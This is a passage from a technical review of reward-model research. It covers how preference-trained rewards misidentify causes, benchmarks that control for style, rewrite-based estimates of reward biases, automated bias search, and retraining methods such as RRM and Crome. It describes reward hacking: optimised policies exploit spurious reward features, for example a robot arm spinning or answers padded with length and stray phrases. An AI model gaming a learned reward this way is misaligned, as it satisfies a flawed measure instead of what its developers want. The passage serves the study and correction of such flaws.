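Preference comparisons allow a partial check of whether a single score per answer explains the raters' choices. If it does, the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. In an example adapted from Xing, A is truly better than B and B better than C. Raters prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62%, because the flaw in C is only obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.5. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores B at 0.33, A at 0.27 and C at 0, so it ranks B first even though A is better.

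Xing applied the loop test to votes between language models on Chatbot Arena and found more inconsistency than sampling noise should produce (p = 0.008). The loss from using a single score was small, about 0.003 bits per vote. Pooling votes from many people and prompts can create loops even when voters are paying attention. The result was also weaker when ties were counted as half-wins.

The loop test can't detect a simple preference for longer answers. If raters add a fixed bonus per word to their judgement of each answer, the bonus cancels around every loop, a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and the fitted reward includes the bonus.

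### Near-perfect test accuracy and poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration of the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so they could produce preference labels without human error. They recorded 324 attempts by a competent policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and labelled all 52,326 pairs by true reward. A small network learned a reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning then optimised a policy against it.

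| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the reward was at fault, not the optimiser. The test pairs came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs, and in those attempts success is easy to tell from flailing.

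The reward model's inputs included distractor features, which play no part in the true reward. For Reacher, these were the joint angles, joint angular speeds and target coordinates. The true reward depends only on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the force used. In the training data, fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward, and after optimisation the arm folded up and spun. Removing the distractors drastically improved performance on Reacher.

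It did not help in Feeding, because the problem there came from a feature that belongs in the true reward. Nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, so the data could hardly distinguish the distance between spoon and mouth from the signed difference in their positions. The network learned the signed difference, and the optimised robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A developer could name every quality attribute correctly and still get this failure, because the data did not show how the attribute behaves outside a narrow range.

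Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training, sampling ten attempts from the current policy in each of 50 rounds, but the problem persisted. Training on labels with random errors gave similar test accuracy but much worse policies, whereas Skalse and colleagues found that such errors are beneficial in theory. Their theorem assumes enough data to measure each pair's win rate exactly, which a single label per pair does not provide.

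Learning from comparisons did not fail on every task. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, a reward learned from 7,140 or more pairs roughly agreed with the true one. Comparisons worked well when one input feature determined nearly all of the quality. The reward models were small networks with a few dozen numbers as input, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's reward models, which start from pretrained language models. The warning about test accuracy still applies, as the UltraFeedback experiment shows.

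### Which additions remove which ambiguity

Comparing answers across prompts removes the separate constant that could otherwise be added to each prompt's rewards. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, where raters compare sequences with different starting points, only one constant remains, shared by all sequences. Few developers need these comparisons, since the prompt constants don't affect the optimal policy.

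Pairs of answers in which two features vary separately settle the relative weight of those two features, but not of features that still occur together. If the padded answers in a dataset also repeat themselves, a dislike of repetition will look like a dislike of length.

Pairs that differ in only one feature are more informative, because no other feature can explain the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating such pairs and asking raters for their reasons, but tested neither. These pairs show whether a feature affects raters' choices, but that feature may not make the answer better. They can also be used to estimate the default in Xing's formula. If a developer has decided that padding adds nothing, the true gap between an answer and its padded version is zero, so the log-odds for the pair equal the default. If raters pick the padded version 60% of the time, the default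 is about 0.4 in its favour. The developer could subtract this from the log-odds for other pairs, if the default is the same for them.

Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the confounding that arises when people judge answers to their own questions. Raters still differ in what they want, and a single reward averages over those differences.

Knowing each rater's objective removes that part of the ambiguity, but only where raters with different objectives judged the same kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on an extended version of Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with synthetic labels for the combinations that the original lacked. They told the reward model which objective each label followed. When helpfulness raters saw only helpfulness prompts and harmlessness raters only harmlessness prompts, accuracy on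 the swapped combinations (helpfulness labels on harmlessness prompts, and the reverse) was 54–55% for all three designs. When prompts were independent of objectives, it rose to 60% for the plainest design and 64% for the best, which was trained to remove information about the objective from its internal features. The best design beat the plainest by three points when 10% of the pairs were swapped, but had no advantage when none were, so the better architecture helped only when the data contained some swapped pairs.

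Response times help to distinguish a small gap between two options from a rater's low attention. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people judging which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, as people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. This signal is weak and comes from a simple visual task, and slow answers could also come from careful raters.

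Theorems showing that quality factors can be recovered from a network's internals also rely on added assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker assumptions can be enough when the data come from several environments.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. The feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints. For a given decision, they find the option whose worst loss over this set is smallest, and use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is.

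In the opening example, suppose the weight w on facts lies anywhere between 0 and 1. If two answers are like those in training, the labels are enough to choose between them without risk, because the longer one has more facts and is better by the same amount for every w. Now suppose one answer has an extra fact but is 50 words shorter. It is better by one point if w = 1 and worse by one point if w = 0. The labels don't help with this choice, and choosing either answer could lose a full point.

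Votes on a padded pair would shrink the feasible set, but the result would be only as reliable as the assumption about how raters choose. If the padded version wins 60% of the time and raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, w must be 0.6. If it wins 60% of the time because raters default to the longer response, the true value of w may still be 1. The constraint would then exclude the true reward, and the worst-case guarantee would no longer hold, because it assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set.

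## Measuring what a reward model responds to

Preference comparisons may not determine how much weight a reward model should give to facts and how much to wording, but a trained model applies some particular weighting. Developers can investigate that weighting by scoring more answers with the model, which takes very little compute and no additional raters. The hard part is choosing answers so that a difference in their scores can be traced to a particular feature.

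### Benchmarks that control style

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Many benchmarks took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly all the answers in *RM-Bench*. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors, which human annotators checked. For code and maths, they sampled it repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong answer, checking them with unit tests or known solutions. For safety questions, the bad answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful replies.

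They then made three versions of every answer: a detailed one with Markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type), the same text without the formatting, and a concise summary. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a good and a bad answer. The styles match in three "normal" comparisons, the good answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" ones, and the bad answer has it in three "hard" ones.

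One of their examples is about Schrödinger's cat. A short correct answer that mentions superposition scored 4.48 on a public reward model. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an empty clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward, among the best at the time, scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Hard accuracy alone doesn't measure style bias, because a reward model that ignored style but couldn't detect errors would also score about 50%. The drop from normal to hard accuracy measures style bias better, since the errors are the same in both.

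The style versions also differ in content. In the chat questions, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. The concise answers leave out a lot of accurate information, so a reward model that prefers the detailed answer may be rewarding what that answer gets right. The benchmark always labels the answer with a factual error as worse, which is reasonable for a maths problem but more debatable for a long answer with one slip.

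*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. One set of questions instead has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score on these depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers, so a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would lose marks.

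Malik and colleagues did not make matched style versions, and surface cues still predict many of the labels. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text datasets, searched the benchmark for such cues. The table compares these cues with the scores of the top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 84.1%.

| Domain | Top reward model's score | Surface cues that predict the label |
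|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | Length and formatting, mainly in the bad answers |
| Safety | 96.7% | Apologetic refusals |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | Markdown headers |
| Several right answers | 81.2% | Length |
| Maths | 77.6% | A teacherly opening |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | None found |

This model and every other model near the top score lowest on the domain with no detectable cue. This is consistent with cues inflating the other scores, but it is weak evidence. Checking whether a text avoids the letter "u" may be hard for a reward model, and *UNMASK* tested the labels but not whether any reward model uses the cues.

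Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with how well it worked in best-of-n sampling. The score was a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning, where results could degrade badly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. Neither benchmark measures how strongly a reward model responds to a particular feature, which a developer would need to know to correct the response.

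### Correlating the score with a feature

The obvious way to get such a number is to measure the feature in many answers and see how the score varies with it. Some features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters for length and the number of line breaks for paragraphs. For a feature that is either present or absent, the simplest estimate is

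average score of answers with the feature − average score of answers without it.

The naive estimate of the effect of length is the difference in average score between long and short answers. This estimate is biased because informative answers are longer, so a reward model that rewarded informativeness and ignored length would still give long answers higher scores on average. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

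Comparing only equally informative answers would solve the problem, but it requires a measure of informativeness, and anyone who had one would hardly need the reward model. The naive estimate can also understate a real preference for length, for example if the long answers in a test set happen to contain more typos.

### Rewriting an answer twice

An experiment avoids the shared cause by changing the feature and leaving informativeness alone. Let Y(1) be an answer with the feature and Y(0) the same answer without it. The average treatment effect is the average of

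R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)),

where R is the learned reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out to estimate it by having GPT-4o produce the missing version of each answer. A typical instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

GPT-4o doesn't follow the last part of that instruction. It corrects typos, tidies the layout and smooths the prose whatever feature it has been asked to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the feature together with GPT-4o's editing. Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original value of the feature, and to compare the two rewritten texts. Both have been through GPT-4o, so its editing affects both sides. (The name stands for rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator.)

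Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimate for a single answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The average over all the answers estimates the treatment effect. The original's own score never enters the calculation.

One example tests the correction on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives the opening vowel an apparent effect of −2.0. A second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. The corrected estimate compares the two rewrites,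 so it is zero.

The invented scores below also include a shared cause. Suppose a reward model gives one point per fact, 0.5 for tidy formatting and 0.2 for being long, so the true effect of length is 0.2. The test set has four answers, and GPT-4o tidies the formatting of every answer it rewrites.

| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 4 facts, tidy | 4.7 | 4.5 (short) | 4.7 (long) |
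| Long, 3 facts, tidy | 3.7 | 3.5 (short) | 3.7 (long) |
| Short, 2 facts, untidy | 2.0 | 2.7 (long) | 2.5 (short) |
| Short, 1 fact, untidy | 1.0 | 1.7 (long) | 1.5 (short) |

The naive estimate is 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7 points, more than thirteen times the true effect, because the long answers also have more facts and better formatting. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.2 for the two long answers and 0.7 for the two short ones, an average of 0.45. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2 in every row.

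### When the correction works

Reber and colleagues prove, under two main assumptions, that their estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

- The side effects of rewriting follow the same distribution in both directions. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, one from the feature and everything that rewriting leaves alone, and one from the side effects. Fixing a typo must be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

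The proof uses the second assumption to write each rewritten text's score as the sum of a part that depends on the feature and a part that depends on the side effects. Under the first assumption, the side-effect part has the same average in both texts, so it cancels in the subtraction. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate.

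The first assumption may not hold for length, because GPT-4o may well add information when it lengthens an answer and may drop some when it shortens one. Suppose that in the example each lengthening also adds a fact and each shortening removes one. Every row would then give 1.2, and a second rewrite would not correct the error, because only one side of the comparison has the extra fact. The estimate would still fairly measure the effect of GPT-4o lengthening an answer, but not the effect of a policy padding one. A more specific instruction, such as to add words without adding information, would help. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instruction changes which attribute the experiment measures.

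Rewriting can't sensibly change some features. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to find such cases and dropped datasets where the feature made no sense.

### How the estimates behaved in experiments

They tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer or could reasonably guess it. In the film reviews, they added typos only to those that started with a vowel, and gradually raised the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

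A second experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since a classifier trained to detect positive reviews should respond little to length. The test sets, built from about 9,000 reviews, varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% down to zero. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite estimate remained small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed constant. These experiments show that the method resists correlations in the test data, but not that it measures the size of a real effect correctly, because the true effect in both was about zero. A further experiment with helpfulness, which should have a positive effect, gave a nearly constant estimate under similar changes to the data, but the correct value is unknown.

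On public reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias others had reported may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with a successor from NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. Double rewriting showed less improvement on length than the naive method did, and its results suggest that the successor may have started to penalise complexity.

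The paper's printed examples help show why the estimates differ. They include eight randomly chosen explanations from the web, with scores, mostly around 0.1, from a reward model called ArmoRM. Four of these were short to begin with. Lengthening them raised their scores by 0.029 on average, and shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004, so most of the gain came from something that remained after the shortening. This may be GPT-4o's polish, or it may be leftover length, since the shortened versions aren't really short. One began as a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and after both rewrites each item still had an explanation attached. If the second rewrite undoes only part of the first, the method understates the effect of length.

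This evidence therefore doesn't justify the claim that length bias is mostly an artefact. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with several other biases.

Averaging can also hide an effect. Counterfactual invariance, set out earlier, requires that changing the feature never changes the score. An average effect of zero is a much weaker condition, since the feature can still raise some scores and lower others. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding is usually the relevant one for over-optimisation, because a policy learns to pad answers that were not padded before.

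### Searching for features nobody listed

Before double rewriting can be used to test a feature, someone has to name that feature. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to do this. They wrote summaries of 20 topics, from Python debugging to requests for emotional support, and generated user prompts for each.

1. Six language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
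2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, ranked by score, and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores it saw, so that it would look for features that seem bad.
3. Another language model adds each proposed feature to answers with as few other changes as possible. The average rise in the reward model's score is the strength of the bias.
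4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the same pairs. The search keeps features that the reward model scores up and the judge votes down.
5. A language model proposes variations on the survivors, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, from the family that topped RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates, which they retested with three different rewriting models. They counted a feature as a bias if it passed a significance test on both the reward model's scores and the judge's votes with at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten passed. The table shows three of these, followed by two that failed.

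| Feature added | Topic of the prompts | Rise in score, by rewriter | Judge preferred the edited answer, by rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
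| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Long paragraphs in place of short lines | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.2 points predicts winning 77% of comparisons, but the judge picked the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. The best reason to search automatically is that it can find features people wouldn't think to test, such as triple spacing.

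The TikTok result shows how much a measured effect can depend on the rewriter. The effect was 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini but less than one point with each of the other two rewriters. Across all 17 features, the score changes that two rewriters produced for the same answer had a correlation of only about 0.5. Requiring the rewriters to agree removes effects peculiar to one of them, but not effects of tendencies that all three share, and Wang and colleagues did not rewrite twice. Some edits also changed more than the named feature. Adding the advice about distress made a five-word refusal to discuss a conspiracy theory more than three times as long, so part of that effect may come from length, or from offering the user something beyond a refusal.

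Averaging over topics can also hide a reward model's response to spacing. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics and found that scores rose on 13 and fell on seven. They rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and fell by 3.68 for workplace emails. The mean of the 20 effects is 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have concluded that the reward model does not respond to spacing.

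To find out what the search can miss, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worst when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature, because there was little to compare. Only seven of the 20 topics yielded any candidates, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have found every bias.

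*RewardExplainer* (2026) ran a smaller search on a different reward model. It generated explanations for 50 scored pairs and kept those that held up when the answers were edited. It found six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten public reward models using word lists validated by psychologists instead of edited answers. The reward models differed significantly on several dimensions of human value, and the paper traces such differences to the language models they were built from. Some of what a reward model rewards may therefore come from its original language model and not from the preference comparisons.

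### From a measured effect to a verdict

Measuring a feature's effect on the reward does not show whether the feature should affect it. A developer should want helpfulness to have a large effect, for example. The judgement that the effect of the advice about distress is a fault is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's opinion that the edited answers are worse, and a clinician might disagree about some of them.

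The effect of a bias on the reward for test answers also doesn't show how often an optimised policy will exhibit it. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike anything the reference policy produces. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why. Triple spaces and invented quotations each add about 1.2 points of reward, so at β = 0.2 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of either by exp(6), or about 400, if the answers are otherwise equally good. About 1.6% of the sampled answers to questions about made-up events already contained an invented quotation, and from that rate the optimal policy would put one in 87% of answers. If the reference policy used triple spaces in one answer in a billion, the optimal policy would still use them in fewer than one in a million.

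The calculation also assumes the effect stays the same as the policy changes, but two reward models that agree on every answer in an audit can still disagree about answers outside it. An audit can find a fault in a reward model, but a clean result covers only the features and answers the audit included.

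## Training on edited pairs that change one feature at a time

When an audit finds that a reward model adds points for padding, the developer can train it again on extra pairs in which quality and length vary separately. In the earlier example, every relevant fact took 50 words. The reward gives w points per fact and 1 − w points per 50 words, and any w fits the original comparisons. Suppose the developer adds pairs of equal length in which one answer has an extra fact, and labels that answer the winner. The gap in reward is w, so training pushes w up. It can push w past 1, because the labels always favour the extra fact and a larger gap always fits them better. At w = 3, each 50 words of padding lowers the reward by two points. If the developer also adds pairs with the same facts in which one answer is 50 words longer, and labels them ties, the gap is 1 − w and training pulls w back towards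 1, so the dataset needs both kinds of pair.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates new pairs without editing, by reusing answers to other prompts. Its causal graph has two possible influences on a preference. The contextual signal depends on the prompt and both answers, while context-free artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, depend on the answers alone. An answer about tides keeps its length and bullet points when attached to a question about tax, but it loses whatever made it a good answer.

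For each prompt, they take the chosen and rejected answers and add the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts picked at random. Six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Two rules label the other 14:

- An answer to this prompt beats an answer to another prompt (eight pairs).
- Two answers to other prompts tie (six pairs).

The first rule assumes that even the rejected answer is acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it in reply to that prompt. That assumption is doubtful when the rejected answer complied with a harmful request, because the rule then ranks it above a harmless but irrelevant one.

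Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and kept only the new pairs where its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and lengths were much closer to balanced in the enlarged data.

They trained pairwise models from Google's Gemma-2-9B. These models read two answers together and pick one instead of scoring each separately. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

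They then tested policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's bias towards long answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Here the reward model labelled pairs of the policy's own answers.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary and RRM | Raw win rate, ordinary and RRM | Average characters, ordinary and RRM |
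|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9%, 47.7% | 50.1%, 53.2% | 3,072, 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5%, 62.8% | 57.6%, 63.0% | 2,992, 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5%, 52.5% | 41.1%, 43.3% | 2,416, 1,723 |

The raw gains are only two to five points, but the policies achieved them with much shorter answers. Dropping the tied pairs lowered the length-controlled rate for DPO only slightly, from 52.5% to 51.7%.

The 50-word example suggests that training on the enlarged data need not remove the causal effect of artifacts on the preference, contrary to Proposition 3.2 in Liu and colleagues' paper. A reward for words alone no longer fits, because it would give a long off-topic answer a high score. But a reward that counts words in on-topic answers and gives every off-topic answer zero produces the same gap as a reward for facts on every pair, original or borrowed. No borrowed pair sets an on-topic answer beside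 a padded version of itself, so the data don't rule out a reward for padding. Whether a real network learns to ignore length everywhere, or only off topic, depends on its inductive bias.

### Crome, traced through one prompt

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to edit answers into more targeted pairs. They assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and a few quality attributes, and that this dependence is the same for different raters. In one example, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer explains how greenhouse gases and land use warm the planet. The rejected answer has a similar table without most of the explanation, followed by a stray "See Table 1 for additional information."

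1. Gemini reads the prompt and both answers and lists five attributes with weights: accuracy 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1.
2. For each attribute, it names five things that raise or lower it. Explaining how the gases trap heat raises accuracy, for instance.
3. It degrades the chosen answer on each attribute in turn. In the accuracy version the gases "make the sky brighter", and in the completeness version the description column is empty. It also upgrades the rejected answer on each attribute.
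4. A further prompt asks whether each edit changed the named attribute significantly and left the others alone. Nine of the ten edits passed. The failure was the more concise version of the rejected answer, which had lost the table's header row.
5. The nine edits become nine labelled pairs. The chosen answer beats its five degraded versions, and four upgraded versions beat the rejected answer.
6. For neutral pairs, Crome attaches two answers, original or edited, to an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. Another of the paper's examples puts two answers about a play by John Fletcher under a question about serial-port standards.
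7. A filter like RRM's discards the pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right.

Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. Editing and re-pairing gave 21 times as many, and checking and filtering cut this to about 3.5 times. The training loss is

L = −Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − λ Σ ½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where the first sum covers original and edited pairs, the second covers neutral pairs, d is the difference in score between two tied answers, and λ is 1. The tie term costs 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.13 when they are two points apart. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in the tie term, which would reward gaps between tied answers. This must be a slip.) Gemini's weights from step 1 do not enter the loss, so a fault in formatting counts as much as a false claim.

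The nine pairs isolate single features less cleanly than intended. The accuracy, completeness and clarity upgrades all add nearly the same sentence, that the gases trap heat in the atmosphere. All four approved upgrades also delete the stray reference to Table 1, which has nothing to do with accuracy or completeness. In eight of the nine pairs the better answer is also longer, sometimes by only a few words. So for this prompt, the edited pairs repeat much of the correlation they are meant to break, and the neutral pairs have to undo it. Reber and colleagues rewrote twice because their rewrites also changed more than the named feature.

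Crome's neutral pairs leave the same gap as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the tie labels teach a reward model that favours bullet points to reward them only when the content is relevant. The model can still reward bullet points in every answer a policy is likely to write, since those answers are relevant.

### Accuracy on standard and altered benchmarks

All the reward models in this table are pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained using UltraFeedback. reWordBench applies 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, such as typos, paraphrases and added web addresses. reWordBench was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and report results for 23 of the changes.

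| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

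As in the robot experiments, the three reward models have nearly the same accuracy on pairs like those in training. Crome's largest gain over RRM on RewardBench is in safety. Extra data alone does not explain Crome's lead, because RRM with 50% more examples still averaged 82.6%. On RewardBench 2, Crome scored higher than RRM on factual accuracy (65.3% against 55.8%) but lower on maths (61.8% against 66.1%) and precise instructions (31.9% against 37.5%).

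Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward model that scores each answer separately. In that form, Crome averaged 85.5% on RewardBench and RRM averaged 83.5%, but Crome scored three points lower than RRM on hard chat. Crome's advantage also shrank when the original data were better. With 20,000 pairs from the Skywork preference data, Crome scored 81.6% on reWordBench and RRM scored 79.7%.

Srivastava and colleagues tested length separately on 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome got 83.2% right, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary model 63.5%. Some of these correct answers are probably refusals, which tend to be shorter than the harmful replies they are paired with, so part of the gain may come from better scoring of safety-related answers rather than a weaker bias towards length.

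### Best-of-n with Crome

The best-of-n test used answers that Gemma-2-9B generated for the 2,985 RewardBench prompts. Each reward model chose one answer per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the choices under instructions to put content ahead of style, formatting and length.

| n | Crome's choice preferred | Ordinary model's choice preferred | Tie | Crome's share, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
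| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

The comparison with RRM gives almost the same figures. Crome's win rate rises with n, but so does the baseline's, because ties become rarer. Crome wins about two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties at every n, so harder selection neither widened nor narrowed its lead. Best-of-32 reaches only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, against the roughly 10 that Gao and colleagues tested.

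The safety results show what selection did to each reward model. On WildGuardTest, a set that includes harmful prompts, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer rose with n for all three:

| Reward model | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| RRM | 32.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Crome | 32.2% | 36.4% | 39.4% |

Crome slowed the rise without stopping it. Refusals of harmless prompts were about equally common for all three at n = 32, around 6%.

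With DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.4% for the ordinary reward model, 56.2% for RRM and 59.9% for Crome. The raw win rates, in the same order, were 77.7%, 79.6% and 78.5%. The RRM policy wrote slightly longer answers than the ordinary one (3,774 characters against 3,572), whereas in Liu and colleagues' own experiment it wrote much shorter ones. Both experiments started from Gemma-2-9B, but Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture of eight data sources, so RRM's effect on length may depend heavily on the data.

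### Editing length alone

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the length of an on-topic answer while keeping its meaning, an edit that RRM lacks. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write two sets of variants. Content-fixed variants keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding or removing filler. Length-fixed variants stay in the same length band and lose facts or detail. A classifier checked that the content-fixed variants had kept their meaning. It removed about 1% of the variants or fewer, so either the edits were very good or the check was lenient.

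Kim and colleagues use the content-fixed variants to find pairs decided by length. Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once GPT-4o-mini has condensed A to B's length. They call this a flip, and they count a pair as length-biased when more than half of its variants flip. By this rule, 47% of the pairs were biased. For these, they add the condensed A and B to the training data with B as the winner, along with pairs in which an original answer beats its length-fixed, degraded variant.

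This relies on a stronger assumption than labelling A and its condensed version a tie. Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers have about the same length, any preference between them reflects content. But the reference model's preference at equal length could also be a mistake, or it could result from detail that A lost when it was condensed. In the 50-word example, a condensed A still has more facts than B, so the new label would be wrong.

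The table compares a reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before and after full retraining on the new pairs. Guessing would score 50% on every row. Retraining seems to have removed the model's bias towards length but improved little else.

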